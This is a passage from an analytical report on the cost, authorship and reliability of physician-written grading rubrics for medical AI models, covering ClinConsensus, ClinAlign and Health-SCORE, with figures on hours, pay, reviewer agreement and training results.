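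The points in this example differ more than the content does. The first fellow valued all four shared criteria equally, while the second gave the stage two and a half times as many points as radiation. Suppose one answer covers only the stage and surgery, and another covers only chemotherapy and radiation. With the first fellow's points, the two answers tie at 20 on the shared criteria, so a model would learn nothing from comparing them. With the second fellow's points, the first answer scores 8 and the other scores 5. Two authors can therefore agree on what a good answer contains and still train a model differently. The third fellow's decision on the points may have mattered as much as the extra criteria.

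With the origins of all the criteria, the project could also estimate how many points both fellows had missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by comparing two separate catches, and the same method works for two lists:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_A \times n_B}{m}$$

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the lengths of the lists and $m$ is the number of shared entries. In the example this gives 6 × 5 / 4 = 7.5, only slightly more than the seven criteria already found, so a third author would probably have added little. The method assumes that the two lists are independent, but obvious points occur to everyone, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Developers could still apply it to a few hundred double-authored rubrics to learn whether a second author is worth the cost, and for which kinds of question.

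Zhao and colleagues also had two fellows grade the same answers by 424 of the finished criteria. Their kappa was 0.518, well above the 0.37 for HealthBench's consensus criteria but almost the same as the 0.51 in the Japanese study, where a single specialist had settled each rubric. The guidelines for writing the pancreatic cancer rubrics even required criteria that a student preparing for medical school could apply. Double authorship mainly improves a rubric's coverage, so there is little reason to expect it to make individual criteria easier to grade.

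The fellows' rubrics were much more demanding than those GPT-5 wrote from the same instructions and sample answers. The 22 models in the test scored 17.9 points higher on average under GPT-5's rubrics, and the best reached 95.2%. The ranking hardly changed, with 18 of the 22 models moving by one place or less, so the cheap rubrics were nearly as good for choosing between models. They would probably be worse for training, because a strong model already meets almost all of their criteria. The comparison does not show whether one fellow's rubric would have been just as demanding, since the human version combined two authors and a reviewer. The model-written rubrics in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), a study of 823 clinical encounters, likewise skipped a validation step that the clinicians' rubrics had to pass.

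Second readers also find mistakes in the criteria the author wrote. In the Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, reviewers flagged 67 of roughly 900 criteria, and Hisada and colleagues traced about a third of these problems to the original English rubrics. That is about one original criterion in forty. The true rate is probably higher, because the specialists who adapted the rubrics could already have corrected some faults.

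One of the flawed rubrics was for a 50-year-old who asked which cancer screenings to have. Two criteria, worth seven points each, rewarded general lifestyle advice and a list of checks for other conditions, such as diabetes and poor eyesight. Four other criteria penalised straying from the question. Each criterion looks sensible alone, so a reviewer who reads them one at a time could approve all six. In another rubric, on leg cramps, reviewers doubted the evidence for rewarding any mention of low calcium, magnesium or potassium as a cause, but kept the criterion with a note.

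The language model that drafted the Japanese versions detected some of the internal inconsistencies, but only the physicians identified criteria that were clinically redundant or required too much detail. A developer with limited physician time could therefore have a model check whole rubrics for contradictions first, and reserve the second physician for questions of clinical judgement.

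## ClinConsensus: ten to twenty physician-hours per case

Most projects publish how many criteria they produced but not how many hours their physicians worked. Alibaba has released both for ClinConsensus, its Chinese-language test of medical models. Zheng and colleagues report that 141 physicians built 2,500 cases in 36 specialties. Each case has a reference answer and exactly 30 criteria, which makes 75,000 criterion instances, counting a criterion once for each case that uses it.

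### Half an hour per criterion

Physicians needed about 8 hours to write an easy case, 12 for a medium one and 16 for a hard one. Independent review added two to four hours per case.

| Difficulty | Cases | Authoring hours per case | Authoring hours | Review hours | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 900 | 8 | 7,200 | 1,800–3,600 | 9,000–10,800 |
| Medium | 800 | 12 | 9,600 | 1,600–3,200 | 11,200–12,800 |
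| High | 800 | 16 | 12,800 | 1,600–3,200 | 14,400–16,000 |
| **All** | 2,500 | 11.8 on average | 29,600 | 5,000–10,000 | 34,600–39,600 |

The total is 14 to 16 hours per case, or 28 to 32 minutes per criterion instance. Spread evenly, the work is 245 to 281 hours per physician, or six to seven full working weeks.

The half hour per criterion includes time spent on the reference answer and the scenario, which physicians either invented or adapted from a real patient's anonymised record. But many criteria are repeated across cases, and only about 42% of the instances, or 31,500, occur in a single case. If the repeated criteria had taken no time, each unique one would have taken 66 to 75 minutes.

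The total authoring hours may not include the time physicians spent grading model answers or working on cases they later dropped. Before accepting a case, they graded three models' answers to it by hand, and they dropped the case if the models met at least half of the criteria. The 2,500 cases they kept required 225,000 verdicts, or 3,750 hours at one minute each. Two groups totaling 135 physicians also gave up to 345,000 verdicts to check the automated graders. That would have taken up to another 5,750 hours at the same pace, though it was done to test the benchmark rather than build it.

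### RMB 40 an hour

Zheng and colleagues put the cost of construction at about RMB 1.6 million (roughly $230,000). That works out to RMB 640 per case, RMB 21 per criterion instance, and RMB 40 to 46 (about $6) per physician-hour.

The rate is less strange in China than it would be in the United States. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), an unrelated team at Peking University, surveyed 1,324 physicians in four regions for *Extended working hours, income, and multidimensional wellbeing among physicians in China*. Those in hospitals took home an average of RMB 9,363 a month and worked 53.8 hours a week, or about RMB 40 an hour after tax. Pay was higher in the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Average Annual Wages of Employees in Urban Units in 2025*, where health and social service workers outside the private sector earned an average of RMB 146,266 before tax, or about RMB 70 an hour for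 a 40-hour week. This average includes nurses and administrators as well as physicians.

So the implied rate is about what a hospital physician takes home for ordinary work. That is still low for extra work on top of a 54-hour week, particularly if the RMB 1.6 million also covered recruitment, software and project managers. The hours may be too high, since eight, twelve and sixteen hours are exactly one, one and a half and two working days, and look more like estimates than timesheet records. If the cost is right and physicians earned RMB 100 an hour, the money would have paid for 16,000 hours, or 13 minutes per criterion. Or the cost may cover only some of the work, for instance if Alibaba's own staff did part of it or some physicians worked for little or no pay.

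The published figures don't show which is wrong, if either is. A developer planning a similar project should budget from the hours and local fees, because a project elsewhere may not be able to match the RMB 1.6 million cost. At $100 an hour, the stated hours would cost $3.5 million to $4 million.

### A bank of 73 shared criteria

ClinConsensus has a tiered design, but its tiers overlap more than HealthBench's do. For each case, the authors chose suitable criteria from a shared bank of 73 on safety, communication, evidence, fairness and Chinese regulations, adapted them, and added their own until they had 30. On average, about 17 of the 30 also appear in other cases.

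Many of the shared criteria would suit a chatbot in any country, such as recommending care with enough urgency or avoiding needless alarm. Others are specific to China, such as directing patients to the right level of its tiered hospital system, preferring Chinese guidelines to foreign ones, and not suggesting drugs that the national regulator has not approved. A physician writing alone could easily forget such requirements, so a bank of shared criteria helps make each set more complete with little extra work.

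Some entries, however, are about the system rather than a reply, such as whether it has a mechanism for user feedback or is equally accurate in several languages. No grader can judge these from one answer. An author can skip them, but a developer who attached the whole bank to every training conversation would add useless criteria, since every answer would get the same verdict on them.

Zheng and colleagues illustrate the rubrics with a 62-year-old man who has had high blood pressure for ten years. He had chest tightness on exertion and then chest pain at night with sweating, which may indicate a heart attack. The listed criteria include classifying the situation as an emergency, using urgent language, giving warning symptoms early, covering both drug and non-drug options, and warning about the risks of prescription drugs. These all closely follow entries in the bank. Guidelines call for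 an electrocardiogram and a troponin blood test, but the corresponding criterion, at least in the paper's summary, requires only a "substantive clinical workup", which a vague answer might satisfy. Physicians seem to apply their case-specific expertise partly by choosing relevant entries, which should take much less time than writing new ones.

Models met the shared criteria 60.2% of the time and the case-specific ones 38.8%. Case-specific criteria were also harder in HealthBench, but its consensus criteria leave far less room for improvement than the shared criteria in ClinConsensus.

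Because the number of criteria is fixed at 30, an author with 18 important points has to find 12 more, and an author with 40 has to drop 10. Zheng and colleagues score every criterion equally, so recognising the man's emergency counts as much as naming a Chinese guideline.

### Three workstreams and their reviews

The physicians worked in three workstreams, whose review ranged from sampling 10% to 30% of cases to fully reviewing about 80%. Senior clinicians also audited about a fifth of the cases that passed the model screening. They checked whether each criterion was correct, necessary and consistent with guidelines, and had failing cases revised or removed.

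These percentages are hard to reconcile with two to four hours of review for every case. If reviewers had read only a fifth of the cases, review would have taken 1,000 to 2,000 hours instead of 5,000 to 10,000, and the implied pay would rise to about RMB 51 an hour. The sampling may instead have been in addition to a basic check of every case, since at least two licensed physicians worked on each one.

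Auditing a sample works well for estimating how many cases are flawed, but it leaves the flaws in the unsampled cases. If 250 of the 2,500 cases contained a serious mistake, an audit of a fifth of the cases would catch about 50 of them and miss about 200. This may be tolerable in a benchmark, because the flaws affect all models and partly cancel out in a ranking, but they would not cancel out in training.

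Screening cases with models could also have raised the share of flawed cases. Suppose the three models typically meet 55% of reasonable criteria. A case with 30 reasonable criteria would then exceed the 50% limit and be dropped. If four of the 30 were so unreasonable that no answer met them, the models would score about 48% and the case would be kept. Difficult cases are useful in training data, but filtering for difficulty requires careful review afterward, and most cases here may not have had one.

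### What "consensus" means here

One physician wrote a typical ClinConsensus criterion and at most one other checked it, so despite the name, these are single-author criteria with a review by the usual standard. The bank draws on broader sources, including existing tests, published research and interviews with experts. But interviews don't require experts to agree, so this wasn't a formal consensus process either.

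Another Chinese test, *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025), uses "consensus" in a sense closer to the ordinary one. Its 30 criteria apply to the whole test and are based on clinical expert consensus, and 32 specialists developed and reviewed 2,069 questions to match them. The experts agreed on what to test in general, and individual specialists supplied the cases.

Someone buying or reusing criteria would expect disputed requirements to have been removed if they took "consensus" to mean that several physicians independently endorsed each criterion. A single reviewer can catch a wrong dose but is less likely to reject a requirement merely because other physicians would consider it optional.

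Physicians also disagreed about what it takes to meet a criterion. In one case, a patient with diabetes had chest tightness, near-fainting and a blood pressure of 160/98. Two groups of physicians graded two models' answers to this case using the same criteria. Their agreement, measured by macro-F1, was 0.921 on Grok 4.1 Fast's answer but only 0.253 on Claude Opus 4.6's. Many of the disputed criteria required explicit instructions, such as when to call an ambulance, and the groups disagreed on whether the general advice in Claude's answer was enough.

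Zheng and colleagues picked this example from the cases with the lowest agreement, so it is not typical. But 0.253 is well below the roughly 0.5 expected from coin tosses, which points to a different grading rule rather than scattered mistakes. Adding a sentence to the grading instructions on whether implied advice counts could settle many verdicts at once, and would cost far less than a panel discussion of each criterion.

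### Physicians meet a third of the criteria

Zheng and colleagues asked attending physicians at top-tier hospitals to respond to 285 randomly chosen cases to find out how many criteria a competent answer meets. A separate group of physicians graded the responses. The responses met 2,904 of 8,550 criteria (34%), an average of 10.19 out of 30. The median was 9, and the middle half of the responses met between 6 and 14.

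The 11 models tested met more, averaging between 12 and 16 criteria per case across the whole benchmark, even though the project had discarded cases that earlier models handled well. Their grader, GPT-5.1, was probably also stricter than the physicians. In an earlier version of the paper, GPT-5.1 graded physicians' responses to 250 cases and found that they met an average of only 7 criteria. On models' answers, its pass rates averaged 8.7 percentage points below those of a grader trained on physicians' verdicts. That is 2.6 criteria out of 30, enough to explain most of the gap between 7 and 10.

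The project uses the physicians' average as a threshold. If a response meets $s$ criteria, its score is

$$c = \frac{\max(0,\ s-9)}{21}$$

so 9 criteria earn nothing, 10 earn 4.8% and 15 earn 28.6%. Since the physicians' median was 9, at least half of their own responses would score zero. Zheng and colleagues say that the threshold is not a standard of clinical safety, and these results make that caution necessary. As a training reward, the formula would also make all answers below ten criteria tie, however much they differed.

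The experienced doctors left out two thirds of what other doctors had asked for. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to physicians writing from the viewpoint of their own specialty and putting the most urgent points first, while the rubrics are meant to cover nearly everything relevant. This is plausible for the man with chest pain, since a doctor might tell him to go to an emergency department at once and leave diet for a later visit. But his case did ask for a follow-up plan, so the question partly called for a longer answer.

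Some of the missed criteria may still be worth having, because a model can mention a drug interaction that a busy or tired physician would miss. Others may have been added only to reach 30 criteria. Training on those would teach a model to write long answers in which the urgent advice is harder to find. Answer length had almost no correlation with score overall (0.06), but the correlation rose to 0.21 after adjusting for the model and the case. The adjusted figure is more relevant to training, which compares answers by one model to one prompt.

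The existing calibration data could help separate useful criteria from padding. Because the shared criteria recur across cases, the project could count how often physicians' responses met each one, then reconsider those they almost never met or give them fewer points. For the case-specific criteria, it could ask the physicians who wrote the responses whether each of the 5,646 criteria they missed reflected an oversight, an optional extra or a mistake in the rubric. At a minute per criterion, this would take 94 physician-hours, less than 0.3% of construction time. If most turned out to be optional, rubric authors could write much shorter lists and use the time saved to cover more cases.

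## ClinAlign: physicians edit model drafts, then agree on 119 principles

ClinConsensus's physicians spent most of their hours writing cases and criteria from scratch. Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the Alipay payment app, instead had a language model draft the rubrics and asked physicians to correct them. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting 7,034 rubrics, which were made for training. It reports that 111 physicians worked a total of 632.2 hours at $24 an hour, which cost $15,172.80.

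### What 5.4 minutes had to cover

The team started with 103,575 questions that people had put to chatbots, each with competing answers. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, picked out the 7,034 medical ones, which then went through four steps:

1. Three physicians independently chose the better of two answers.
2. GPT-5.1 received the question, both answers and the majority's choice, and drafted 7 to 20 criteria.
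3. One physician flagged criteria that were wrong, unclear or missing.
4. A second physician checked the changes and the updated rubric. If the two disagreed, the rubric went back for another loop.

The bill works out to 5.4 minutes and $2.16 per example. A ClinConsensus case took more than 150 times as long. The rubrics needed 1.34 loops on average, so the physicians had a lot to do in those minutes:

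| Task | Per example | In total |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better answer | 3 | 21,102 |
| Reviewing the draft | 1.34 | 9,425 |
| Checking the review | 1.34 | 9,425 |
| **All tasks** | 5.68 | 39,952 |

If the 632.2 hours cover all of this work, each task took 57 seconds on average. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs two and a half minutes to read two 300-word answers, so three physicians would need seven and a half minutes in total. Either the answers were short, the physicians skimmed them, or the total leaves out some of the work. Lyu and colleagues do not break it down. Even if choosing between the answers took no time, each review or check would have lasted only two minutes, or 6 to 17 seconds per criterion.

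A physician can spot a dangerous dose or an absurd requirement in a few seconds. Looking up a guideline takes longer, and so does working out what a good answer should contain before reading the draft.

*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* describes a more thorough process, in which twenty clinicians spent 919 hours on rubrics for clinical notes. That comes to 17.7 minutes per accepted rubric, or about $29.50 at $100 an hour. A typical rubric had five criteria and one author, who could start from a blank page or a pre-filled draft. A rubric written entirely by a model cost two cents. A ClinAlign example usually had more criteria, and as many as five physicians worked on it, but at $100 an hour it would cost about $9, less than a third of the $29.50.

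Each clinician first picked the best and worst of several notes, and the project accepted a clinician's rubric only if a model grader using it scored the best note above the worst in every run. Just over half of the 5,797 rubrics passed this test. Ant Group could run a similar test without more physician time, because it already knows which answer the physicians preferred. Its drafts might pass too easily, since GPT-5.1 also had that information, but comparing their results with those of the final versions would show whether the edits helped.

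### Three votes on the better answer

The three physicians were unanimous on 55.2% of examples and split two to one on the rest. All three pairs of physicians agree when the vote is unanimous and only one pair agrees when it is split, so two physicians agreed about 70% of the time (0.552 + 0.448/3). The reported kappa is 0.47, a little under half of the possible improvement over chance. Kappa is $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, so $p_e$ must be about 44%. It would be at least 50% with only two options, so the physicians could probably also declare a tie.

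This kappa measures physicians' agreement on which answer is better, not whether they accept the same criteria or would grade by them the same way. The votes were still worth collecting, because physicians matched the original chatbot users' choices only 60% to 64% of the time.

GPT-5.1 received the majority's choice but not the size of the majority, so in about 3,150 examples it wrote criteria to justify a preference that one of the three physicians did not share. A developer could give these examples less weight in training, or leave them out, at no extra cost.

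### Good drafts or deferential reviewers

The two reviewers accepted 5,297 rubrics (75.3%) in the first loop, 1,083 (15.4%) in the second and 654 (9.3%) in the third. No rubric needed a fourth loop, and the team dropped none. These figures are consistent with the reviewers settling every dispute, but also with a process that ended after three loops or with tired reviewers giving in, as Delphi panellists sometimes do.

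The high acceptance rate in the first loop could mean that GPT-5.1 wrote good drafts or that reviewers approved whatever looked plausible. The rate does not show which explanation is right, because the second physician saw each rubric after the first had revised it, and Lyu and colleagues do not report how much the first physician changed.

Other projects have also found that physicians change little in model drafts. In *CLR-voyance*, Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) had a model write rubrics for hospital cases using the patient's later records. One group of physicians modified 3.4% of the criteria and another modified none, which fits either explanation. Hisada and colleagues report better evidence that drafts can be good, from the Japanese adaptation of HealthBench. Specialists adopted the model's version of 80.7% of criteria and rewrote only 4.4%. The blind reviewers objected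 to 6.7% of the rewrites and 5.0% of the adopted drafts. With only 45 rewrites, that difference means little, but the drafts were apparently no worse than the physicians' text. However, the model was adapting existing criteria, which is easier than deciding what to require.

Models do less well when they write rubrics from scratch. In *RubricBench* (2026), a comparison of model-written and human rubrics, the best automatic method recovered only 53.8% of what the human rubrics required. The model-written rubrics also contained more unnecessary criteria. When a user asked for something impossible, the human rubric required the answer to say so, while the model's rubric checked for particular software libraries. *RubricRAG* (2026) found only a moderate match in meaning between the physicians' criteria in HealthBench and those that a small model wrote unaided. *Baichuan-M2* (2025), which describes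 a Chinese medical model, reports that the draft rubrics were too uniform and sometimes missed the core points of a case, so clinical experts selected and weighted the criteria. GPT-5.1 is stronger than some of these models and had two answers to compare, but if its drafts had similar gaps, careful reviewers would have needed to add criteria to many of them.

Experiments show that people often defer to a model's suggestions. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 online workers to label the themes in quotations from community discussions. A majority of workers chose 40% of the model's labels when they had not seen them, and 81% to 87% when they had. Unanimous agreement with the model's labels rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%. The suggestions saved no time. Two reviewers who see the same draft may therefore agree because of the draft, so their agreement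 is weaker evidence than agreement between two physicians who write separately. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), annotators questioned a model's labels at first but grew more comfortable with them over time. ClinAlign's physicians performed about 360 tasks each on average, so they could have grown more comfortable with the model's drafts in the same way.

Those annotators were not physicians, but physicians also defer to AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of them, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others,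 a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. About 70% of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The scores cover all six cases, so the effect on the three altered ones was probably larger.

Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experienced physicians too, though less than inexperienced ones. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. ClinAlign's physicians included attending and chief physicians, but their seniority would not have fully protected them from being misled by errors in the model drafts.

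Physicians do not always defer, however. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals at a New York health system used only 19.4% of AI-drafted replies to patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics, in which an analysis of physicians' notes could not detect whether the chatbot had assisted the consultation. But clinicians in both studies could ignore the model and carry on with their work. ClinAlign reviewers had to explain any objection, and a disagreement led to another round, so approval was the quickest option.

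*For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, reports that omissions may be especially hard to spot. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a note, nearly as much time as ClinAlign's physicians had for their whole task. The ClinAlign physicians' edits probably removed many visible mistakes, but the finished rubrics may still contain the drafts' omissions.

Ant Group could measure this by planting errors in 200 drafts, deleting an essential criterion from 100 and adding a wrong one to the other 100, then sending them all through the usual process. With two reviewers spending two minutes each per draft, the test would take about 13 physician-hours and cost $320. The share of planted errors left uncorrected would indicate how reliable the review is.

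### From thousands of criteria to 119 principles

Many of the physicians' edits concerned the same few things, such as safety warnings and ways of communicating uncertainty. The team therefore turned recurring criteria into general ones, which it calls principles. It sorted them by four features of a question:

| Feature | Categories | Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | not urgent, possibly urgent, emergency | 13 |
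| Uncertainty | enough information, resolvable by asking, resolvable only by examination or tests | 8 |
| User's expertise | layperson, professional | 10 |
| Task | 21 types, such as medication safety or interpreting test results | 88 |

GPT-5.1 first assigned every rubric to the categories it fitted. Within each category, software grouped criteria with similar meanings, and GPT-5.1 summarised each group in one sentence. The software then regrouped the summaries, reducing about 60 sentences to one each time, until fewer than 100 remained in the category. GPT-5.1 condensed these into five candidate principles. Across 29 categories, this gave the physicians at most about 145 candidates, which they edited and merged into 119 principles.

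One principle is that answers to possibly urgent questions should calmly convey how serious the problem could be and list the next steps in order, including when and where to seek care. Another is that answers to questions that only an examination can resolve should state the limits of remote advice and avoid a definitive diagnosis.

The list was short enough that the physicians had time to think about it, and they noticed that none of the model's proposed task types properly covered questions about surgery and other procedures. Patients often asked such questions, so the physicians added a task type for them.

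Lyu and colleagues write that physicians refined the principles until they reached consensus, but do not say how many took part, how they voted or what counted as consensus. The principles are therefore consensus criteria, but they were developed without a formal process for reaching agreement. The time spent on them is also unknown, because the published hours seem to cover only the 7,034 examples.

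The team then had GPT-5.1, rather than physicians, use the principles to write rubrics for 16,872 more medical questions. The model classified each question, retrieved the matching principles (22.9 on average), and turned them into 7 to 20 specific criteria. For the man on warfarin who asks about ibuprofen, it might retrieve principles for a layperson's question about medication safety, one of which could require the answer to address interactions with other drugs. GPT-5.1 would have to supply the fact that ibuprofen raises his risk of bleeding, and no physician would check it.

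Each principle applies to about 3,250 of the new questions on average, which justifies spending much more physician time per principle than the 5.4 minutes per example.

The principles saved less money than one might expect. Physicians could have reviewed drafts for all 16,872 questions in roughly 1,500 hours for about $36,000, at $2.16 per question. If they were paid $100 an hour, the principles would have saved about $150,000. The case for principles is much stronger if a proper review takes longer than ClinAlign's did.

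### Training results

Lyu and colleagues first tried training a small model without reinforcement learning. They had GPT-5.1 write 9,000 answers tailored to the rubrics of 3,000 HealthBench questions, then trained the model to imitate those answers. Its score on those questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but its score on 2,000 other HealthBench questions showed no lasting improvement.

They then trained two models with GRPO, using rubrics as rewards and eight answers per question. Qwen3-4B has 4 billion parameters, and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion but uses only about 3 billion at a time. The open model Qwen3-32B graded the answers, and its grading matched GPT-4.1's 87.6% of the time. Besides HealthBench, the table covers LLMEval-Med, a medical test based on patient records and expert-written scenarios, and Arena-Hard-v2, a set of difficult general requests. Most of the comparison models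 date from 2025.

| Model | HealthBench-Hard | HealthBench overall | Arena-Hard-v2: hard | Arena-Hard-v2: creative writing | LLMEval-Med: reasoning | LLMEval-Med: safety and ethics | LLMEval-Med: understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B before training** | 5.2 | 40.6 | 15.0 | 13.2 | 39.2 | 66.1 | 49.8 |
| with unedited drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 34.9 | 50.5 | 39.2 | 85.3 | 52.6 |
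| with physician-edited rubrics | 22.9 | 51.0 | 39.7 | 55.3 | 46.1 | 81.7 | 55.9 |
| with rubrics from principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 37.0 | 51.0 | 42.2 | 80.7 | 52.6 |
| with principles and more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 41.2 | 61.3 | 44.7 | 87.2 | 55.4 |
| **Qwen3-30B-A3B before training** | 15.0 | 46.8 | 33.9 | 34.9 | 54.9 | 67.0 | 52.1 |
| with principles and more questions | 33.4 | 59.5 | 74.6 | 79.4 | 59.8 | 79.8 | 57.8 |
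| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 | 77.0 | 63.4 | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.2 | 50.0 | 46.7 | 73.5 | 65.7 | 76.2 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.0 | 46.1 | 44.5 | 53.3 | 59.1 | 62.3 | 59.3 |
| o3 | 31.6 | 59.8 | 85.9 | 88.8 | 63.8 | 66.9 | 65.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 34.6 | 59.8 | 63.9 | 57.8 | 75.2 | 54.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.5 | 52.0 | 79.0 | 90.8 | 73.5 | 72.5 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.0 | 47.9 | 50.0 | 61.5 | 60.4 | 57.3 | 58.8 |
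| Baichuan-M2-32B | 34.7 | 60.1 | 45.8 | 69.2 | 64.2 | 63.8 | 64.2 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-72B | 18.2 | 47.9 | 43.2 | 55.3 | 56.9 | 56.3 | 49.5 |

The physician-verified set raised the 4B model's score on HealthBench-Hard from 5.2 to 22.9. With the whole framework, the 30B model reached 33.4, above OpenAI's o3 but slightly below Baichuan-M2. Baichuan-M2's developers also had experts refine model drafts, then used a model to expand the set.

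### What each step added

The results for the 4B model allow a partial breakdown of the HealthBench-Hard score:

| Change | Score before | Score after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on unedited drafts | 5.2 | 21.2 | +16.0 |
| Replace the drafts with physician-edited rubrics | 21.2 | 22.9 | +1.7 |
| Replace those with rubrics from principles | 22.9 | 24.4 | +1.5 |
| Add 16,872 questions | 24.4 | 27.2 | +2.8 |
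| Use the 30B model instead | 27.2 | 33.4 | +6.2 |

The drafts alone produced about nine tenths of the gain from the physician-verified set. But they already reflected physician input, because GPT-5.1 wrote them to fit the majority's preference. The comparison therefore measures only what the physicians' editing added.

Editing mattered more on other tests. It improved six of seven measures, raising the overall HealthBench score by 4.1 points and the medical reasoning score by 6.9, but the safety and ethics score fell by 3.6 points. These are single results without error margins, so the smaller differences could be noise. Still, gains on so many measures suggest that the physicians did more than approve the model's drafts.

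The case for the principles is weaker. On the same 7,034 questions, they scored 1.5 and 0.1 points higher than the physician-edited rubrics on the two HealthBench measures, but 1.0 to 4.3 points lower on the other five. HealthBench also tests emergencies, uncertainty and missing context, so principles organised around urgency and uncertainty may suit it particularly well. At best, the principles roughly matched physicians' edits to individual rubrics, which is still useful for a developer who wants to cover new questions cheaply.

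Adding questions improved all seven measures. In a separate test, Lyu and colleagues trained the 4B model on between 1,000 and 20,000 questions, using the same amount of computation each time. The HealthBench-Hard score rose with every increase, though most of the gain came before 5,000. This supports covering more questions, but it does not show that the rubrics for the extra questions needed the principles. Lyu and colleagues did not compare their model with one trained on the same 16,872 questions using rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote unaided.

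It is also unclear how much of the data the main runs used. They usually stopped within 20 training steps, with a batch size of 64. If the batch size counts questions, such a run used at most 1,280 of them, less than a fifth of even the smaller set. The extra questions could then have helped only by changing the mix, and most of the physicians' edits would not have been used in training.

Model size accounts for much of the final score. The 30B model scored 9.8 points higher than the 4B model before training and 6.2 points higher after, gaining 18.4 points to the 4B model's 22.0. Lyu and colleagues trained the 30B model only on the largest set, so the effects of the principles, the physicians' edits and data volume on its gain cannot be separated.

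Longer answers may explain some of the improvement in both models. An extra 500 characters adds about three points on HealthBench, but Lyu and colleagues do not report answer lengths. In a similar experiment by Nagar and colleagues, the trained model covered more of the required points than GPT-5, but its answers averaged about 8,300 characters, compared with 3,000 for GPT-5.

The principles can also improve answers without training. Lyu and colleagues had models classify a question, retrieve the principles, write a rubric and revise their draft answer against it. Scores on HealthBench-Hard rose for every model they tried, but levelled off after a few rounds of revision.

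## Training experiments that change only the source of the criteria

ClinAlign compared physician-edited criteria with unedited drafts, but the same language model wrote the drafts for both. Two other medical projects compared criteria from different sources while keeping the training questions and most of the method the same. Yang and colleagues compared physicians' conversation-specific criteria with shared criteria distilled from them. Zhu and colleagues compared criteria from one language model with criteria that three models proposed independently.

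### From 5,000 specific criteria to 29 shared ones

Yang and colleagues, at the American health company Optum, started from HealthBench's health data tasks because leading models scored lowest on them. Software represented the meaning of each physician-written criterion as a list of numbers and grouped similar criteria. One group, for example, included a criterion against changing a patient's details and another against inventing laboratory results. Experts then corrected the groups, removed outliers and settled on one general criterion for each group. The resulting method, Health-SCORE, has 29 criteria.

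Some of the 29 criteria suit almost any medical answer, such as the ban on inventing clinical information the user has not reported. Others are narrower: one requires the layout of a SOAP note, a standard format for clinical records, and another requires only that the answer provide a combination therapy. A language model therefore rates each criterion's relevance to the prompt from 1 to 5, and only criteria above a fixed threshold count towards the reward. An average of 11.5 criteria remain per prompt, close to the 10.5 that physicians attached to each conversation. This automatic selection matched the physicians' rubrics 83% of the time.

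The team trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, with rewards from different sources. It tested them on new conversations, using the physicians' specific criteria. These are the smaller model's scores on health data tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Criteria used as the reward | Criteria per prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One general instruction to do what the user asks | 1 | 0.278 |
| Criteria retrieved from existing rubrics | not reported | 0.307 |
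| Criteria that GPT-4.1 wrote for the prompt | 7.8 | 0.321 |
| The relevant ones among the 29 shared criteria | 11.5 | 0.345 |

Model-written criteria achieved about two thirds of the shared criteria's improvement over the single instruction. Yang and colleagues describe the shared criteria as competitive with the physicians' conversation-specific ones, which suggests a score that was close but no higher. The test favoured the conversation-specific criteria, because its own criteria came from the same physicians and had the same form, so this is a good result for the shared ones.

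The shared criteria beat the generic and model-written ones on two further tests with less familiar material, HealthBench-Hard and the Chinese benchmark with 30 general criteria. On HealthBench-Hard they helped the larger model most, and on the Chinese test they gave the best result at both model sizes. General criteria should transfer well because asking for missing information is useful with any patient, unlike knowing the right dose for one patient. The Chinese test may also suit the shared criteria especially well because its designers started from general criteria too.

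Training shortened the model's answers, so longer answers do not explain the gains. The original model's answers averaged 683 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 425 after training on the physicians' specific criteria and 364 after training on the shared ones. One of the 29 criteria penalises long or redundant answers, which may account for some of the difference in length.

The small gaps in the table may not be reliable, because the team trained each setup only once and its error estimates account for the choice of test conversations but not for random variation between training runs. The difference of 0.024 between shared and model-written criteria could be noise. All the training and evaluation took only about 30 GPU-hours, so several repetitions would have required little compute.

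The 29 shared criteria may also have had a small advantage, because they seem to summarise the rubrics of the whole theme, including those for the test conversations. The theme has 477 conversations with an average of 10.5 criteria each, or about 5,000 in total. There were also about 5,000 links between specific and general criteria, since the 500 that two experts checked were a tenth of them. The general criteria cannot reveal the answer to a test question, but they can reflect what its authors tended to reward.

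### Relevance mattered more than source

Selecting the relevant criteria had a far larger effect than changing where they came from. With all 29 criteria on every prompt, Qwen3-8B scored 0.051 on health data tasks, much worse than with one general instruction. With only the relevant criteria, it scored 0.345, an increase about twelve times the gap between shared and model-written criteria.

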